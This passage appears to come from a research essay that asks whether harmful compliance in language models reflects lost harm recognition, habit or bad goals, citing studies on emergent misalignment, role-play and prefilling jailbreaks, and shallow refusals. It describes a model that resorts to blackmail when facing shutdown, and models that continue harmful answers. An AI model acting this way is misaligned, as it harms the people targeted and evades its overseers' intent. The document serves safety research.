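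Some evidence suggests that retraining changes models' priorities. Vaugrante and colleagues asked their retrained GPT-4.1 models what they would prefer to do, including when their actions might cause harm as a side effect. On a scale where 1 means always choosing the harmful option, the original models scored 0 and those trained on wrong trivia averaged 0.92. When a question states the harm outright, a failure to notice the harm can't explain the choice. But models trained on insecure code averaged only 0.19, so not every misaligned model states such preferences. Like self-ratings, these answers may just be what the character the model is playing would say.

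Other evidence suggests that the training changes what a model treats as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used truth probes, scaled so that typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. In a misaligned Llama 3.3 70B, false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people responsible moved 0.28 towards true. When they trained the same model to play historical figures, the figures' outdated beliefs moved by only 0.05. The misaligned model also defended 56% of false claims when challenged, compared with 14% for the role-playing models.

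A model that treats the denial of an atrocity as closer to the truth might see less harm in writing such a denial, which would be a change in how it recognizes harm. But Sturgeon and colleagues measured truth rather than harm, and they warn that the probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds. Weckauff and colleagues asked misaligned models to score harm, but the low scores for harmful answers could have come from guessing.

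Models that only comply with harmful requests do not necessarily fail to recognize harm or lack concern about it. Orgad and colleagues found that removing the weights behind harmful answers did not reduce emergent misalignment, while removing a different small set of weights did. Harmful answers and emergent misalignment therefore seem to have at least partly different causes.

### Equal behaviour with unequal judgement

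The two retrained Qwen models are the best example of models that behave similarly but judge harm differently. When asked directly, both gave answers that scored close to the maximum for harmfulness, but only the reward-trained model still judged the requests much as the original did. Harmful compliance therefore doesn't show whether a model can still recognize harm. A developer who measured only the attack success rate would see two similar models, even though a short instruction made one safe on those requests and barely affected the other.

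The reward-trained Qwen's failure is harder to classify than its correct judgements of harm suggest. In terms of the three grades of recognition, harm was reportable, but there is little sign that the model used this recognition when answering direct requests. It may have represented the harm and given it too little weight, the signal may not have reached the decision, or the model may have stopped assessing harm unless asked. Researchers could usefully measure the model's score along its harmfulness direction while it answers plain requests, then restore the score to the original model's level. If the score had fallen and restoring it brought back refusal, the model was probably failing to recognize harm as it answered, even though it could do so in an audit.

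Retrained models provide only limited evidence about how jailbreaks work. A model trained with rewards to comply with harmful requests can keep its ability to judge harm, but a role-play prompt could produce the same answer in an unmodified model through a different mechanism.

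## Whether complying despite recognized harm is a failure of goals

The reward-trained Qwen model rated harmful requests severely and answered them anyway. It is tempting to conclude that its goals were at fault. The argument for that conclusion has four steps:

1. The model recognized that the request was harmful.
2. It was able to refuse.
3. It complied.
4. So it ranked complying above avoiding the harm.

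A grader can check step 3 by reading the answer. Steps 1 and 2 are harder to establish, and step 4 follows from them only if some ranking of goals determined what the model did.

### The case for blaming the model's goals

Suppose a shop assistant knows that a customer is 15 and that she isn't allowed to sell him a knife. She could easily decline, but she sells it to him anyway. She wasn't mistaken about the facts and nobody forced her, so she must have cared more about something else, perhaps the money or avoiding an argument.

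The Qwen model seems to be in the same position. A short instruction to reflect made it refuse again, so it still had the knowledge and the ability to do so.

Some models explicitly rank another goal above avoiding harm. In one trace from the blackmail test, quoted by Kutasov and colleagues, a model facing shutdown noted that using a man's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but put its "primary directive", serving American interests, first. After training on ethical advice, the model considered the same threat and rejected it as manipulative. It recognized the problem both times, which suggests that its priorities had changed. But it had also described the threat as "an ethical gray area" in the earlier trace, and in the later one it described it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. Training may therefore have changed how wrong the model judged blackmail to be, as well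 as how much weight it gave that judgement.

### Recognition that does not reach the decision

Whether complying despite recognized harm is a failure of goals depends on what "recognized" means. Models often recognize harm in the sense that it can be decoded from their activations, but it doesn't follow that their goals failed. That conclusion is much more plausible if the information reached the decision about whether to refuse, but few experiments have established that it did.

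Transmission failure falls between these two meanings, and it could be a lack of ability or a lack of concern.

Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusal in Llama by repairing the effects of role-play attacks, which suggests that the attacks had caused a failure of ability rather than of goals. If the repair put back information about harm, the later layers would still produce a refusal when they had that information. But the repair may instead have supplied the decision to refuse. A cleaner repair would restore only the harm signal, at an earlier layer, and the model would still answer matched harmless requests.

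Even a clean repair would leave room for disagreement about whether the failure was one of goals, as a human case shows. Another shop assistant knows that she must ask young customers for proof of age. With a long queue and a customer telling her a story, she sells a knife to a 15-year-old without asking. She would have asked if a colleague had reminded her. Most people would call this a lapse, not a sign that she values the customer's story above the law.

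Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't distinguish a lapse from a bad priority. A reminder would show that the assistant has the ability, and her behaviour fits the goal of keeping the queue moving, so by their criterion her goals have failed.

Distraction can still be evidence of what someone cares about. If a shop assistant forgets to check ages whenever the shop is busy but never forgets to take the money, she probably doesn't care much about the age check. An experimenter could look for the same selectivity in a model by adding an instruction unrelated to safety. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests and follows an instruction to use metric units in 95% of its answers. A role-play frame then cuts refusals to 5%. If metric use falls to 20%, the frame disrupts instruction-following in general, and the failure looks like distraction. If metric use stays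 at 93%, the frame has disrupted only refusal, which looks more like a lack of concern.

People who write jailbreaks keep the ones that defeat refusal, so a model under attack may lapse selectively even if it cares about harm. A conscientious shop assistant would also lapse selectively if a thief had practised distracting assistants during the age check. Selective lapses are therefore better evidence of low concern in ordinary use than under attack. The SEAM agents were not under attack, and they neglected budget limits even more than safety limits, so their failures look more like distraction. Without evidence of selectivity, it seems more accurate to describe a transmission failure as an inability to use knowledge in a particular situation than as indifference to harm.

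### Refusals that depend on the first few words

Refusing the plain version of a request shows that a model can refuse, but step 2 also requires that the model be able to refuse at the point when it recognizes the harm.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that much of the safety of models of the time often depended on the first few words of their answers. Given 330 harmful instructions, the chat version of Llama 2 7B began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma 7B began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. The base models, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions in Llama's case and 85.4% in Gemma's. When the researchers started the base models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", those rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, because the models had already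 learned in pretraining that harmful content rarely follows an apology.

Qi and colleagues then measured where in an answer safety training had changed the model. For each position *k* in a harmful answer *y* to a request *x*, they computed

$$D_k = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\;\|\;\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

Here π gives the probability of each possible next token after the request and the first *k* − 1 tokens of the answer. The KL divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, is zero when both models give the same probabilities and grows as they differ. If the chat model gives "I" a 90% chance and "Sure" 10%, while the base model gives the reverse, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76. If, later in the answer, only two words are possible and the chat model gives one of them 55% while the base model gives it 50%, the divergence is only about 0.005.

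The chat models diverged sharply from the base models for the first few tokens and much less afterwards. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models continued it much as the base models would have. As Qi and colleagues supplied more of the harmful answer themselves, the share of harmful continuations rose from near zero to over 50%.

The way developers train models may explain why a model continues a harmful answer once it has begun. People who write example answers don't normally start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so training almost never penalizes it for continuing one.

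More recent models are more likely to stop and refuse partway through a harmful answer, but many still continue if the harmful opening is long enough. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) had a deliberately misaligned model write long harmful answers, then had other models continue them from various points. Given the first 100 tokens of an answer, Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time. Given 500 tokens of answers to AdvBench requests, Gemma 2 9B refused 0.4% of the time. A version trained to refuse partway through an answer did so 58.1% of the time, and it refused less often as the supplied text grew longer.

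The models could still refuse at these points. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the template tokens that normally open an assistant's reply, Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate rose to over 95%, even after 500 tokens. The inserted tokens added no information about harm, but they put the model back at the start of a reply, where training had taught it to refuse.

Classifiers that read the activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful conversations from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy, and the separation became clearer as the answer grew longer. Classifiers that read the last word of the answer did much worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has information that its answer is harmful, but that this information is inaccessible during ordinary writing. Alternatively, the inserted tokens might cause the model to form a judgement it had not made while writing, as a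 question about harm might. In that case, the recognition that *HARC* found during harmful answers would be less complete than it looks, and steps 1 and 2 would both be in doubt.

A model that recognizes harm partway through an answer might still be unlikely to stop. Suppose it recognizes the harm after its first sentence and has a 1% chance of stopping before each of the next 10 sentences. The chance that it stops at all is 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 10%. If training raises the chance per sentence to 20%, the total becomes 89%. The ability to refuse is therefore a matter of degree and depends on training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a staged method of preference training with the standard one on three models. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, the staged method suppressed the unsafe words 2.7 times as strongly, on average, as the standard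 method did.

A base model would tend to finish an answer because it continues whatever text it is given. The same tendency could explain why a model has only a 1% chance of stopping, without assuming, as a defender of the goal account might, that the model ranks finishing its answer above preventing harm.

This objection does not apply when a reasoning model identifies the danger in its trace and then begins to help. The model has recognized the harm before it starts its answer, so it can still refuse in the usual way. Step 2 is therefore much better supported in these cases than when a model notices the harm halfway through its answer.

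### Refusal as a habit

Suppose a shop assistant asks for proof of age because the till displays a prompt whenever she scans a knife. One day the prompt doesn't appear, and she sells a knife to a 15-year-old. She knows the law and could have asked, so steps 1 to 3 hold. But she didn't weigh the law against anything, because she had only ever asked in response to the prompt.

Training may likewise have taught a model to refuse by responding to certain cues with certain words, regardless of what an answer would do in the world. If so, the model would comply when a jailbreak removes those cues, and this wouldn't necessarily mean that it had ranked one goal above another.

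Several findings fit the view that refusal is a learned reaction rather than the result of a goal. Models refuse harmless requests to kill Python processes, and Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly every request written in look-alike characters, harmful or not. The stock openings that Qi and colleagues counted also look like reactions. When they retrained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates, with the largest changes in the first few tokens. So little training could easily break a habit of opening with an apology, but nobody knows how many updates it would take to change a goal, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems.

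Cues in the wording can't fully explain why models refuse. When Wu and colleagues steered Mistral and Qwen towards harmful readings of ambiguous prompts, the models usually refused even though the words had not changed, so something closer to perceived harm was triggering the refusals. The closer the trigger is to harm itself, the less a habit of refusing differs from a priority on avoiding harm. A model that reliably refuses when it perceives serious harm, and complies when it perceives little, already does what the developers wanted a concern for safety to achieve.

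### Priority as a pattern of trade-offs

A defender of the original argument could reply that "priority" can mean a stable pattern in which the language model gives up some helpfulness to avoid some harm, whether or not it represents or deliberates about a goal. The toy model's ratio of *b* to *w* describes such a pattern without specifying how the language model produces it. Economists similarly use "preference" to describe consistent choices.

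On this reading, harmful compliance is a failure of goals if the model's pattern of compliance differs from the one its developers intended. Anthropic, for example, intends a particular pattern, because its constitution for Claude gives heuristics for weighing helpfulness against other values.

The reply works only if the pattern really is stable. The made-up figures below show the share of requests that two models refuse.

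| Model and setting | Minor harm | Moderate harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, plain request | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Model A, in a story | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| Model B, plain request | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Model B, in a story | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Model A makes nearly the same trade-off in plain requests and in stories, so its answers to moderately harmful requests reflect a priority in this sense. Model B makes the same trade-off as Model A on plain requests, but in stories it complies however severe the harm is. One could say that Model B ranks staying in the story above any harm or, equally accurately, that the story switches off its refusals. The second description doesn't suggest that the model would sacrifice safety for stories in other circumstances.

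Real models show some stability. In *Unpredictable Safety*, models that had identified the harm helped with surveillance far more often than with trafficking, which looks like a ranking of harms. But rewording can weaken such patterns, as it did for the ambiguous requests in *OpenSafeIntent*.

During role-play, a model's behavior can be stable within a character. In Qin and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers less often as a moral paragon than as a villain, whichever set of tasks it received. Of the jailbreaks, villain role-play fits the four steps best, because the model has usually noted the harm, has not yet begun to answer, and responds in a way that depends on the values in its prompt. But the ranking of villainy above safety seems to belong to the character, so these results don't show that Qwen3 itself holds that ranking in every conversation.

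### What each account predicts about training

Calling a pattern of behavior a priority does little to predict how the model will behave in a new situation. Training experiments can help show whether the pattern reflects a priority, because changing a model's priorities should affect its behavior in more situations than changing how it responds to one kind of prompt.

| Change in training | If refusal is a habit | If it reflects a goal |
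|---|---|---|
| Examples of good behaviour in cases like the test | Helps in the test and similar cases | Helps elsewhere only if it changes the goal |
| Reasons and advice about unrelated cases | Helps little in the test | Can help in the test and elsewhere |
| Superficial features, such as whether tools are available | Matter a lot | Matter little |

Kutasov and colleagues tested most of these. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on a large set of dilemmas like the blackmail test, with answers that discussed ethics. This reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about 1%, but the model didn't improve on separate automated audits for other kinds of misbehaviour. It had learned to behave well in dilemmas of that type, as the habit account predicts. The result is also consistent with the goal account, since a model could learn to pass such dilemmas without changing what it pursues elsewhere.

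The team got the same improvement from a very different dataset about one twenty-eighth the size. In its conversations, a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The assistant faces no dilemma of its own and has no tools, yet training on these conversations changed how the model acted as an agent. The model also did better on an older version of the audit than the models trained on test-like cases. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, compared with about 1% for the full method. Learning to react to this kind of situation would not explain the difference, because both versions used the same situations.

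Training on fictional stories and documents about the constitution also reduced the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19% in one experiment, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. This is hard to describe as training a reaction, because the documents were not prompts and answers.

Another of their results supports the habit account. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety training produced a small but significant improvement on the agent tests, even though the tools were useless for the requests. If the model had learned a general concern about harm from chats, the presence of tools shouldn't have made much difference.

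Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) offer further evidence that examples alone don't determine what a model learns. They first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should act, then on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could learn different values, depending on the specification. The documents seem to have affected how the models generalized from the examples.

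These effects do not always occur. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about aligned or misaligned AI. The documents about misaligned AI made the model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic chat and agent tests. OpenAI calls these early negative results and remains hopeful about other versions of the method. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, however, the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, so the content of the documents or the training around them probably matters.

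Direct training can also generalize well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that improved several safety benchmarks at once. The study covered 10 kinds of failure, including compliance with jailbreaks. The best methods also reduced failures on a benchmark left out of the search and in multi-turn audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Training against several benchmarks may have ruled out narrow reactions that would have satisfied just one. But the models could have learned a broader set of reactions rather than a goal, so wide generalization doesn't prove that they learned a goal.

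Poor generalization could also reflect either a habit or a wrong goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This could happen because the model has learned a habit of responding to particular cues. It could also happen because the model has learned the wrong goal, like the CoinRun agent that learned to run to the right. To tell these apart, researchers need to examine the model's failures in new contexts. A model with the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction and pursue that goal competently, while failures of habit should depend more on superficial details of the prompt.

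The advice experiment is the best evidence here that teaching a model reasons changes more than its reactions, but it concerned agents in dilemmas, not chatbots under attack. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly against a specific jailbreak, because they see susceptibility to it as a narrow problem. Their result could also mean that the model picked up a habit of *writing* about ethics, and that the reasons it wrote then steered its actions.

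An experimenter could test both points by training three copies of a model to refuse the same harmful requests. One copy would learn bare refusals, another refusals that explain the harm, and the third refusals with equally long explanations unrelated to harm. Each copy would then answer unfamiliar jailbreaks and matched harmless requests without writing any reasoning first. If all three improved equally, the habit account would be enough to explain the result. If the copy trained on explanations of harm refused more of the harmful requests than the others while still answering the harmless ones, the training would have changed how the model uses what it knows about harm.
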